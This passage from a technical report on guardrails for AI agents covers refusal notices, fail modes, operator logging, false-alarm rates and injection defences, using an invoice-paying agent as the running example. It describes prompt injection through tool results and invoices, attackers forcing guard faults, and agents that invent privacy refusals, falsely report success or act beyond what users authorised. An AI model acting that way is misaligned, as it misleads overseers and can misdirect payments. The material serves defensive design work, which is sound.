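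A drawback of SilentGuard is that the user rarely gets an answer when a fault persists. It also can't detect faults that keep the three counts consistent. On six types of fault that the researchers added later and tested without a model, it cut wrong counts only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Guardrails for fraud or personal data have no arithmetic identity to check against, so under SilentGuard's rule many of them would only warn. That rule suits questions where a wrong count does about as much damage as a missing count. Paying a forged account is far worse than delaying a payment, so a company could reasonably withhold bank details on weaker evidence than the rule requires.

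If an agent heeds justified and mistaken warnings equally often, warning it amounts to choosing at random between releasing the value and withholding it. On average, that can't do better than always making the better of those two choices. A warning is worth more only if the agent can use it to tell good content from bad, for example by checking a second source.

Claude Code relies on warnings for incoming content. When a probe finds what looks like a planted instruction in a tool's result, it adds a warning for Claude and leaves the text in place. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these safeguards, so the test could show little about what the warning added. Ignoring a planted instruction may also be easier than ignoring the only available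 answer to a question.

### Error messages that agents follow too closely

Some agents have the opposite problem and follow a notice even when its advice is bad. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 949 messages that suggested a next step, half suggested one that depended on something the server couldn't detect, such as whether the reader had a command line.

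The researchers then made tool calls fail in 168 scenarios and varied the error text. They tested five OpenAI models that could only call the available tools. The table shows how often the agent recovered and completed the step for the three kinds of failure where the error text mattered most.

| Error text | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
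| The cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| The cause and a vague step, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| The cause and the name of the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| The cause and a step the agent couldn't take | 45% | 0% | 8% |

An instruction to run a terminal command had the worst effect on GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested. Its rate of recovery from an expired login fell from 75% to 6%. It had a login tool but usually left the user to fix the problem. More capable models may give written instructions more weight, which would make a careless sentence in a refusal more harmful.

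Xu and Wu count a completed step as success, but an agent should usually stop after a guard verdict, so some outcomes counted as failures in the table are desirable for guardrails. Agents that knew only the cause of a permission or rate-limit failure stopped in at least 89% of trials. A refusal that states its cause and suggests no next step may therefore be enough to end the attempt. "Operation failed." is a poor refusal because many agents take it for a glitch and try again. After a guard fault, when a retry is welcome, the runtime should name the call to repeat.

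### Where the notice appears

The position of the notice can matter as much as its wording. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models the same guidance in different parts of the conversation. They attached one sentence to each error, chosen according to whether the agent should repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

When the runtime replaced the failed call with a note about it, Llama models had severe trouble stopping after errors they couldn't fix. They did much better when the runtime kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message. On one benchmark, this placement raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another benchmark, the placement made no measurable difference, and it wasn't the best choice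 for every model.

The note quotes the tool's error text, so an attacker who controls that text could get it into a message that the model may trust as coming from the user. A runtime that puts guardrail refusals in the same place should use only its own fixed wording.

### Refusals that never happened

Agents also report refusals when no guardrail has intervened. In Singh's experiment, described earlier, a line about privacy in the prompt made such reports more common. Nine of the 15 cases under that prompt involved a tool for medical records. One agent, asked for a patient's allergies, blamed privacy and security protocols, although none existed and the tool had only returned unusable data. None of the cases involved financial or stock-control tools, so the invoice agent may be less prone to this.

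Singh points out that an invented refusal looks like good behaviour, so nobody repairs the broken tool behind it. Singh proposes flagging any answer that uses words such as "privacy" or "not authorized" after a tool has returned an empty or malformed result. On the baseline runs, this raised no false alarms but missed the one invented refusal, in which the agent blamed the limits of its functions. In a system with real guardrails, it would be more reliable to give each interception a reference number and have the runtime add it to the user's copy of the answer, so that a refusal without a number would be suspect.

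### What to put in a refusal

The agent needs to know whether the action happened, whether to try again, and what to do next with the tools it has. The table applies this to the invoice agent.

| What happened | What the runtime could return |
|---|---|
| The guardrail timed out before a payment | "The check was unavailable. No payment went out. Call `send_payment` again." |
| The payment call lacked an invoice number | "No payment went out. Add the invoice number and call `send_payment` again." |
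| The guardrail suspects that someone altered the bank details | "A check withheld the bank details. Do not pay this invoice. Tell the finance team, then continue with the next one." |
| The guardrail withheld the confirmation of a completed payment | "The payment went out. A check withheld the confirmation. Do not pay again." |

In the last case, a bare error status could lead the agent to pay twice. The runtime should therefore report in separate fields whether the tool ran and whether the runtime withheld the result. The first two messages also need a retry limit, because a guardrail that is down will time out again.

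The main objection to explaining a refusal is that the explanation can help an attacker. If a customer-service agent repeats the reason for a refusal to an outsider, that person can adjust the request until it passes. Someone who has planted text in an invoice usually can't see the explanation, but a model that has followed the planted text can, and may reword the blocked call. Anthropic limits one version of this problem by hiding Claude's own messages from the classifier, so a misled agent can't argue its way past a denial. However a developer words the refusal, the agent still has its original goal and may look for another way to reach it.

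Leaving out the reason makes little difference when the agent should simply stop. In the search experiment, the three agents that obeyed refusals abstained about four percentage points less often with a bare token than with an explanation. The reason matters more when the agent has made an honest mistake, since it can't add a missing invoice number without being told that the number is missing. For a suspected violation, the runtime can tell the agent only what to do next and send the matched rule, the score and the suspicious passage to the human reviewer.

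## What operators can see after an interception

The agent receives a refusal notice when something goes wrong, but its operators may never find out. If the agent handles the refusal, or the runtime gives it a substitute, the run ends normally and the operators have no reason to check the logs. Keeping the agent running can therefore hide a fault that only the operators could fix.

### The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006

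Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that automatic equipment handles normal conditions well but gives its supervisors too little feedback, so they are unprepared when it reaches its limits. He thought people were wrong to blame industrial accidents on too much automation.

One of Norman's examples is China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot could not use the rudder to counter the uneven thrust. It held the wings roughly level by gradually turning the control wheel to the left, eventually by almost 23 degrees. After about three minutes this was no longer enough, and the aircraft began to roll to the right. It had banked more than 45 degrees by the time the captain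 disconnected the autopilot, and it fell to 9,500 feet before he could stabilise it. Two people were seriously injured.

The crew knew that the engine had failed but not how much correction the autopilot was applying. For most of those three minutes, the position of the control wheel was almost the only sign of that correction. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it gave the captain's failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot only as a contributing factor. In the last seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, he was watching only the airspeed, though an instrument right beside the airspeed indicator showed the bank. So more feedback would have helped him only if he had noticed it.

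Norman accepts that the information was technically available, but considers how people could be made to notice it. If the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the reason. Designers leave such feedback out of automatic equipment because the equipment works without it.

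An agent runtime could report how many tool results it replaces each night, since a status of "completed" doesn't show this. If it normally replaces three and last night replaced 40, the finance team should hear about the increase even if the agent paid every invoice.

### When silence looks like safety

Norman also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low at an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer called out the problem, but the captain didn't answer. He rarely answered such calls, so the first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

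If a runtime reports only problems, operators can't tell whether a night without messages means the guardrail found nothing or never ran. A short report after every run resolves this if it counts checks as well as interceptions. "1,200 calls checked, none blocked" shows that the guardrail was working, whereas "no calls blocked" could also be the result of a crash.

The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. All 228 people on board died in the crash on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. According to the final report of the BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, one of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning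 sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped.

The warning depended on the angle of attack, the same measurement that misled the computers on Qantas Flight 72. The aircraft's computers treated this angle as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and the designers wanted to avoid false warnings. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

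The silence probably did not cause the crash. The crew hadn't responded correctly while the warning was sounding, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning became intermittent. But the BEA found that the warning's stops and starts made it much harder for the captain to understand the situation when he returned from his rest. Flying magazine reported that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

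An agent's dashboard can mislead operators if it shows only the number of blocked payments. If the guardrail crashes and the runtime fails open, that number drops to zero. When somebody restarts the guardrail, the blocks return, and an operator might conclude that the restart caused the trouble and undo it. The dashboard therefore needs a separate state for "no valid reading" and should keep showing the last alarm until a valid check clears it.

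### Gray failure

Large computer systems have a related problem called gray failure, which Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) defined in *Gray Failure* by drawing on incidents in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users finds it unhealthy but its own monitor detects no problem. The table shows the four combinations of user experience and monitor result.

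| | Monitor finds no fault | Monitor finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Users have no problem** | Normal service, or a fault with no effect yet | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| **Users have a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, and repairs can begin |

In one type of incident, a software bug cut off the network connection of virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent). Azure's monitor relied on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a machine is running. The heartbeat travelled by an internal route that did not use the broken connection, so Azure did nothing until a customer complained.

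Huang and colleagues also explain that hiding faults is dangerous even when it works, because nobody replaces a broken component that the system tolerates without detecting. Broken components can then accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate. Small suppressed faults can turn into gray failure and then into a complete outage, and the monitor may detect the problem only at that last stage.

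Redundancy can make things worse. If a request makes m trips through a network and each trip uses one of n switches at random, the chance that it passes through one particular faulty switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

The same formula applies to an agent's lookups. If ten copies of a lookup service share the work and one of them returns wrong values, an agent that makes 30 lookups has about a 96% chance of reaching the faulty copy at least once.

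Suppose a guardrail intercepts a supplier's bank details, the runtime substitutes last month's, and the agent pays the old account. The monitor shows a completed run with no errors and a normal response time. At first the supplier has no complaint, so by Huang's definition this is still a hidden fault. It becomes a gray failure when the supplier notices that the money hasn't arrived, which may take weeks.

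This case is easier to fix than the one in Azure, where no part of the monitoring detected the broken connection. The runtime detects the interception as soon as it happens and only has to report it to the monitor. The monitor can then count a run with a substituted payment detail as degraded, whatever status the agent reports.

Passing on the information doesn't help with violations that the guardrail misses. To catch these, Huang and colleagues suggest measuring something close to what users experience, for example by sending test traffic through the network. A company could run a test invoice with a known correct answer through the agent every night, or check its bank statement against the bank accounts its suppliers have confirmed. Huang and colleagues warn that too much test traffic can further burden a struggling system, but one invoice a night is unlikely to do so.

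### Whether to believe the agent's closing report

The finance team may rely mainly on the agent's own message about what it did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often such messages are wrong in 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The test compares the final state of the database with the correct state, so it does not depend on the agent's account. A false success is a run in which the agent says it completed the task but the database shows that it did not.

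The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of them. If every agent that succeeded also said so, about 7% of the claims of success were false (616 out of 8,762). That rate is low for restaurant bookings but high for payments. The models also differed a lot. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, often after long reasoning about why the action should have worked.

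False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may claim success less often when someone can contradict them, but Advani warns that one set of tasks can't establish that as the cause.

On AppWorld, a test with everyday apps such as email and payments, the share was 75.8%, counting only failed runs in which older models explicitly reported success or failure. Agents there typically read data several times, changed nothing, and then reported success.

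Asking a second language model to judge the run helped little. Advani tried five judges with several prompts and measured how often each one rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. The best judge scored 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise that. The judges relied on confident wording, and they rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. A company that ranks its agents with such a judge would therefore penalise an agent for reporting that a guardrail had stopped it.

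A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. It is still only a filter for human reviewers, and roughly 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped when Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim directly against the state of the system.

None of these failures came from guardrails, and the models are no longer the newest. Advani's comparison, like the monitor in Kaynar's study, would miss a payment to last month's account, because the ledger and the bank both show it as completed. To find the error, someone has to know that the runtime replaced the account number.

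### A record before every answer

Operators have to learn what happened from a record, and faults that break a guardrail may break its records too. Shaw (2026) tested this in *No Decision Without a Record* on Oathpost, the product also used in Shaw's study of four interception points. Oathpost's decision service writes each decision to a database before it answers the agent's runtime. If it can't write the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. A recording failure therefore becomes a guard fault, and the fail mode determines what happens next.

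The records form a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash of the previous record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If somebody alters an old record, the hashes stop matching. But if the newest records disappear, the remaining hashes still match and the chain passes its check. A chain that passes can therefore be incomplete, so Shaw defined completeness separately, through five properties.

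| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | Every decision that a client received appears in the chain exactly once, with the same outcome |
| Single record | No request has more than one decision record |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent |
| Chain intact | The numbering has no gaps and every hash matches |
| Fail mode honoured | A fail-closed role runs a call only after a recorded approval; in observe mode, every call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker |

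Shaw then caused 13 kinds of fault, such as a database crash, a frozen process, a broken network connection and full storage. Each fault was tested in five runs, and five more runs had no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The test program kept its own list of the answers it received, and a checker compared this list with the chain. It found no missing decisions, duplicates or phantom records, and every chain was intact.

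To show that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each record before it was safely on disk. Crashes then destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one loss in each of five runs. Every chain still passed its check, so an auditor with only the chain would have had no sign that anything was missing.

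The fifth property needed a separate test with Oathpost's client library, which runs or refuses the tool call. Shaw found no violation of the fail mode in 17,810 calls, including some made during database, cache and service crashes.

These results come from one laptop, and Shaw built both the product and the checker. Half of the requests in the main test broke the policy, but they came from a role in observe mode, so the study didn't test whether the record of an enforced block survives a fault. It also didn't cover power cuts, dishonest administrators or actions that bypass the service.

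### Recorded does not mean executed

The faults produced records that could mislead a reader. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client never received an answer, and in one case the service recorded an approval and then returned an error. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second timeout in Oathpost's client library. In all these cases, a fail-closed runtime would have refused the call, although the chain might show an approval.

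A fail-open runtime can record the same call as both checked and unchecked. When the cache crashed, the client timed out on 65 calls, ran them and wrote gap markers, but the service later recorded decisions for the same calls. Adding up checked and unchecked actions would count those calls twice. Shaw suggests linking each gap marker to the service's later decision on that call.

For the invoice agent, an approval in the chain does not prove that the money went out. The finance team also needs the tool's own result.

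At low load, writing the record first took about 45% of the service's working time per decision. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of the answers arriving within half a second, though this ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 between repetitions. Each customer has one chain, and the service adds records to it one at a time. Four customers, each with their own service, got about 3.1 times as many decisions in total. Distance from the database matters more, because a delay of 50 milliseconds each way cut the rate to about one decision per second.

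The normal limit would hardly affect the invoice agent. If it makes four calls for each of 300 invoices, the service needs about 20 seconds for the whole night's decisions. A company with thousands of busy agents on one chain would reach the limit quickly. It might keep this guarantee for payments and messages and record harmless lookups less strictly.

### Too many alerts

If every substitution, refusal and guard fault alerts a person, that person will soon stop reading the alerts. Norman raised this objection to his own proposal and called the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people. He wanted equipment to keep its operators informed continuously and unobtrusively, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such equipment.

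Flight 447 supports the objection. In the 46 seconds between the loss of the autopilot and the start of the long stall warning, a different alert sounded for 34 seconds in total. The BEA concluded that this alert saturated the cockpit with noise and that the crew may not have identified the stall warning. Other crews had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings at cruising altitude as false. The rule that silenced the warning below 60 knots was meant to prevent false alarms, so the accident is evidence against both too many warnings and careless suppression of them.

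When Advani's classifier flagged a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong. At that rate, a company with 3,000 runs a night would have to review 300 of them, including 150 false alarms. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in half the cases may begin to skim.

But too little information also makes people careless. In a later essay, Norman argued that automation is most dangerous when it mostly works, because its supervisors learn to expect it to work. The objection to giving people too much information applies most strongly to interruptions, and much less to records they can consult when needed.

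A runtime can therefore record every interception and alert someone about only a few. A payment based on a substitute justifies an immediate alert, because the company may still be able to stop the transfer. A redacted passport number that the task didn't need can wait for the nightly report. If a guardrail outage affects 1,000 calls, the runtime should send one alert that includes the number of calls. A sharp rise in minor substitutions also deserves an alert, even if none of them does individually.

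### What an interception record should hold

When a person does investigate, the record has to show what the agent would have received without the interception, what it actually received, and what it did as a result. The record for the supplier whose bank details the runtime replaced could look like this.

| Field | Example | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original content | The bank details that the lookup returned | To judge whether the guardrail was right |
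| Substitute | Last month's bank details, with their date | To know what the agent relied on |
| Reason | A verdict of suspected fraud, with the rule and its version | To distinguish a guard verdict from a guard fault |
| Execution | The lookup ran; the runtime withheld its result | To find out what has already happened |
| Later steps | The payment, the ledger entry and the report | To know what to correct |

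The original content is the most sensitive part of the record because it may contain the personal data that the guardrail removed, or instructions that could mislead another AI system that reads the logs. The runtime should store it separately, let only a few people open it, and log each time they do. The main record can hold a reference to it.

The company also has to decide how long to keep the original. Shaw notes that the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but companies may want to delete personal data sooner. If the original is stored separately, the company can delete it and still keep the history of the interception, although nobody can then check whether the guardrail was right.

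The list of later steps is the hardest to compile, because everything the model writes after reading a substitute could depend on it. Searching later tool calls for the substituted account number would find the payment but miss an invoice that the model skipped because a substituted list was empty. A safer method is to mark every later step in the run as possibly affected and list exact matches first. If a run processes 300 invoices in one conversation, an early substitution would leave nearly every step marked, which is another reason to start a new conversation for each invoice.

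The marks also have to stay with the data after it leaves the run. If the agent writes the old account number into the ledger and another agent reads it the next day, the second agent's run contains no interception. The ledger entry should carry the reference number of the original interception, so whoever finds the wrong account can trace the payments that used it.

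## False alarms and the cost of each response

Most interceptions may be false alarms, even if the guardrail is accurate. A guardrail usually checks far more acceptable actions than violations, so even a small error rate on acceptable actions can produce more false alarms than correct interceptions. The best response therefore depends on how common violations are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as on the guardrail's accuracy.

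### How many interceptions are correct

Let b be the base rate, the share of checked actions that are violations. Let d be the detection rate, the share of violations that the guardrail intercepts, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that it intercepts. The share of interceptions that are correct is

p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 0.1% of calls are violations (b), and the guardrail intercepts 95% of violations (d) and 1% of acceptable calls (f). Among 100,000 calls, it intercepts 95 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable calls. Only 95 of its 1,094 interceptions, or about 8.7% (p), are correct.

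Better detection hardly changes this. Raising d to 99% raises p only to 9.0%, whereas cutting f to 0.1% raises p to about 49%. The base rate matters just as much. If 7% of calls were violations, 88% of the original guardrail's interceptions would be correct. Developers can raise the base rate by exempting actions that can do little harm from the check. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that people can review those edits through version control.

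False alarms also add up over a run. If f is 1% and errors are independent, about 60% of harmless runs get through 50 checks without an interruption (0.99⁵⁰). At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, about 82% do. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because calls in the same run resemble each other. More runs would then finish uninterrupted, but a few would be interrupted many times.

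A count of interceptions is weak evidence about p. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial by the classifier, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is doing something useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a denial even if none of the actions were violations. A company can estimate p by having people judge a random sample of interceptions. To estimate d, it also needs to plant some violations, because missed violations produce no interceptions to review.

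### What each response costs

Let C be the cost of stopping an action, including staff time and delay, and L the loss if a violation goes through. If the runtime lets an action through after a guard verdict, the expected loss is pL, where p is the chance that the action is a violation. A guard fault produces no verdict, so if the fault is unrelated to the action, the chance of a violation is only b and the expected loss is bL.

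| Loss from a violation (L) | Stop (C) | Let through after a verdict (pL) | Let through after a fault (bL) | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20 | $43 | $0.50 | Stop on a verdict, let through on a fault |
| $50,000 | $20 | $4,342 | $50 | Stop on both |

At these rates, stopping after a verdict saves money if L is above about $230 (C/p), and stopping after a fault saves money if L is above $20,000 (C/b). If L is between those amounts, a runtime that treats verdicts and faults alike loses money on one of them. TrueFoundry's middle setting, which blocks on a violation and ignores errors, fits this range.

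A guardrail can still be useful when p is low. With L at $500, 100,000 calls without a guardrail would cost $50,000 in violations. If the runtime stops every call the guardrail intercepts, the 1,094 stops cost $21,880 and the five missed violations cost $2,500, for a total of $24,380, about half as much.

The comparison treats one loss of $50,000 as equal to 2,500 stops at $20 each, but a small company might not survive the loss and should stop more readily than the calculation implies. The comparison also holds C constant, although false alarms make people less careful. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the cost of a false alarm may include the cost of a violation that somebody approves out of habit.

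Substituting has an expected cost of qM, where q is the chance that the agent or a person takes the substitute as fact, and M is the average harm when that happens. In Kaynar's study, agents fabricated in 19.8% of runs after an empty result. If that is a fair guide to q and M is $500, replacing the bank details with an empty list has an expected cost of $99. This is more than the cost of stopping or the $43 cost of letting the original through.

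An unmarked substitute can be worse than the original because about 91% of the interceptions in this example hit acceptable content. The runtime would mostly replace correct bank details with a false statement that there are none. The empty list would cost less than stopping only if its q were below 4%. A refusal notice with an error status has a q close to zero, but someone still has to deal with the invoice, so it costs about as much as stopping that one call. Substitution clearly costs the least when M is close to zero, as with a redacted passport number that the payment doesn't need.

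### The same calculation with an attacker

The $0.50 figure holds only if faults are unrelated to violations. Suppose the guardrail fails at random on a share g of calls, and an attacker forces a fault on a further share a, all of them violations. The chance that a call with a fault is a violation is then about

(a + bg) / (a + g)

If g is 0.1% and the attacker forces a fault on one call in 10,000, this chance is about 9%. With L at $500, letting a call through after a fault has an expected cost of $46, so the runtime should stop. The two responses have the same expected cost when the attacker forces a fault on about one call in 25,000. Few companies could be sure that attacks stay below that rate if their agent reads invoices from strangers.

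The more reliable a guardrail is, the more likely it is that a given fault comes from an attacker. If g falls to 0.01% and the attacker's share stays the same, half of all faults come from the attacker and the expected cost rises to about $250. A guardrail that rarely fails is therefore safe to leave open only when nobody is deliberately causing faults.

The malformed invoices mentioned earlier also cost money when the runtime fails closed. Handling 1,000 of them at $20 each costs $20,000, though the company can limit this by rejecting further invoices from the same sender.

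### Combining guardrails by vote

A runtime can run several guardrails on the same action and intercept only if enough of them flag it. The table assumes that each guardrail has a false-alarm rate f of 1% and a miss rate m of 5%, and their errors are independent. The last column uses a base rate of 0.1%.

| Intercept if | False alarms | Misses | Correct interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only guardrail objects | f = 1% | m = 5% | 8.7% |
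| Either of two objects | about 2f = 2% | m² = 0.25% | 4.8% |
| Both of two object | f² = 0.01% | about 2m = 10% | 90% |
| At least two of three object | about 3f² = 0.03% | about 3m² = 0.75% | 77% |

With two guardrails, the developer has to trade false alarms against misses. Two-of-three voting reduces both, which is why process plants often use it for emergency shutdowns. At $20 per stop and $500 per missed violation, it would cut the cost of 100,000 calls from about $24,400 to $2,900, not counting the cost of running two more guardrails. If one guardrail times out, the other two still form a majority when they agree.

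These gains depend heavily on the guardrails making errors independently. Suppose a tenth of each guardrail's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as an account number that looks like a credit card number. Two-of-three voting then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.12%, four times the figure in the table, and fewer than half of its interceptions are correct. The miss rate rises to about 1.1%. Guardrails built on the same language model probably share far more than a tenth of their errors, and an attacker will look for text that fools all of them.

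Claude Code's classifier is a real example in which both checks must object. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured both effects:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

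The overeager actions came from sessions in which Claude tried to do more than the user had authorised. At a base rate of 0.1%, adding the second stage would raise the share of interceptions that are correct from about 1% to 17%, but the miss rate, also 17%, was measured on only 52 actions. Both stages receive the same text, with prompts that differ only in the last instruction, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. A third check given the same conversation might well make the same mistake.

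Oathpost's two policy engines, which must agree before the service decides, can also fail together. According to Shaw, both engines evaluate the same policy, so a badly written rule causes errors in both. The service also relies on a single database for its list of tools and its records, and agreement between the engines doesn't help if that database fails.

### LEANGUARD and calls stopped in harmless tasks

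A rule-based guardrail avoids a classifier's guesswork, but it can still block a lot of legitimate work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built one that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that it allows a call only if the policy permits it. It fails closed if the facts it needs are missing or malformed. Its mistakes can therefore come from the policy or the facts it receives, but not from applying the policy to those facts.

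The researchers tested it on DTap, which gives agents ordinary tasks as well as attacks. They allowed the agents to read customers' records and public data but not to change anything. The results below combine data from five Qwen models and leave out episodes that the test couldn't score.

| | No guardrail | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed, all seven areas | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |
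| Direct attacks that succeeded, all areas | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded, telecom only | 55.1% | 2.4% |

In harmless tasks, LEANGUARD stopped 15,291 calls across six of the areas and another 36,511 in the medical area. The medical figure is so high because the guardrail blocked patient registrations, and most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. One blocked call at the start of a task can therefore lead to dozens of interceptions, and a company that counted them separately would overestimate the number of problems.

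Agents completed 1,918 harmless cases without the guardrail that they failed with it. Sankar and colleagues sorted these by the guardrail's first intervention:

| First intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| It refused to register a patient | 992 |
| It refused a change that nobody had authorised | 810 |
| It couldn't work out what the call would do | 67 |
| It failed closed for another reason, such as a missing record | 36 |
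| It never intervened, so the difference was chance | 13 |

The guardrail correctly applied a policy that forbade the calls in the first two groups, so these are false alarms only in the sense that the users had asked for legitimate work. Failing open would have rescued few of these cases, because only about 5% began with a check that the guardrail couldn't complete. The others needed a policy that allowed the job. In telecom, the same restrictions had no downside because harmless tasks rarely needed to change anything.

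If a failed task costs $20 and a successful attack costs $500, LEANGUARD's strict policy costs about $8 per harmless task and saves about $260 per direct attack. Across the seven areas, the policy pays for itself if at least 3% of tasks are under attack, and in telecom it does so at any attack rate.

A second test, τ²-bench, has agents serve simulated customers under policies that allow changes once the customer has agreed. LEANGUARD blocked 1,702 of about 23,700 calls. Of these blocks, 72 were guard faults, caused by how the software that supplies the facts handled price precision. Another 164 calls broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's own. About 14% of the blocks therefore had no basis in the policy the agents were supposed to follow.

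Many of the correct stops prevented nothing serious. When the researchers replayed the runs without a guardrail, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. Most of the other forbidden calls, such as calls to tools the agent didn't have, would have failed anyway. So p can be high while the average loss an interception prevents is low, and a company should estimate both.

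The response to a stop affected how many tasks agents completed. They completed 72.7% with no guardrail and 68.9% when they received a bare denial. When the denial named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly below the unguarded rate. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a similar call that the policy would allow. The search found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong argument values, typically by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search only after the episodes had ended. In live use, the proof would show that the policy allows the new call, but the agent would still have to find out whether the customer wants it.

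### From AgentDojo's detector to selective filters

Early injection detectors show how damaging false alarms become when each one ends a run. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in which a tool's result contained planted instructions. One defence ran a small classifier on every tool result and aborted the agent if the classifier flagged anything.

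With this detector, attacks succeeded in only about 8% of cases, but the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when it was not under attack fell from 69% to about 41%. The agent therefore failed about 40% of the tasks it would otherwise have finished, a loss that Debenedetti and colleagues attributed to "too many false positives". If a task involved five tool results, a false-alarm rate of about 10% per result would be enough to cause that loss.

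Another defence in the same study had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, rather than trying to detect attacks. Attacks then succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Under attack, agents with this defence completed 56% of their tasks, compared with 21% for those with the detector. The defence doesn't work when the agent can't plan its tools in advance. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. The invoice agent is an example, because it needs the payment tool to do its job.

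Later defences are far more accurate and remove less. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general language model to find planted instructions and cut them out before the agent reads the text. On AgentDojo, its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the attackers' success rate were all below 1%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a model trained to remove an imperative sentence only if it could be an injection. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a simple filter between the agent and its tools. On four benchmarks, they reported high task completion and an attack success rate that was zero or the lowest possible.

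Cutting a sentence by mistake does much less harm than aborting a run, unless the agent needed that sentence. An invoice might include the sentence "Please use our new account number", which is an instruction whether the supplier or a forger wrote it. If the supplier wrote it and the filter removes it without leaving a notice, the agent may pay the old account.

Also, even if a filter is accurate on a benchmark, most of its interceptions may be wrong in practice, because planted instructions are much rarer in ordinary invoices than in AgentDojo. At a base rate of 0.1%, a filter that caught every attack and had a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct in only about 9% of its interceptions. Newer tests check for false alarms more thoroughly. *StepGuard* (2026) measures both attack success and task completion on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guardrail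 that blocks all of them will fail harmless tasks.

By default, Pydantic's *prompt injection defender* only reports suspicious tool results, so a company can first measure p on its own data. Developers can then set it to replace results it rates as high risk before the model reads them.

### Fail modes by class of action

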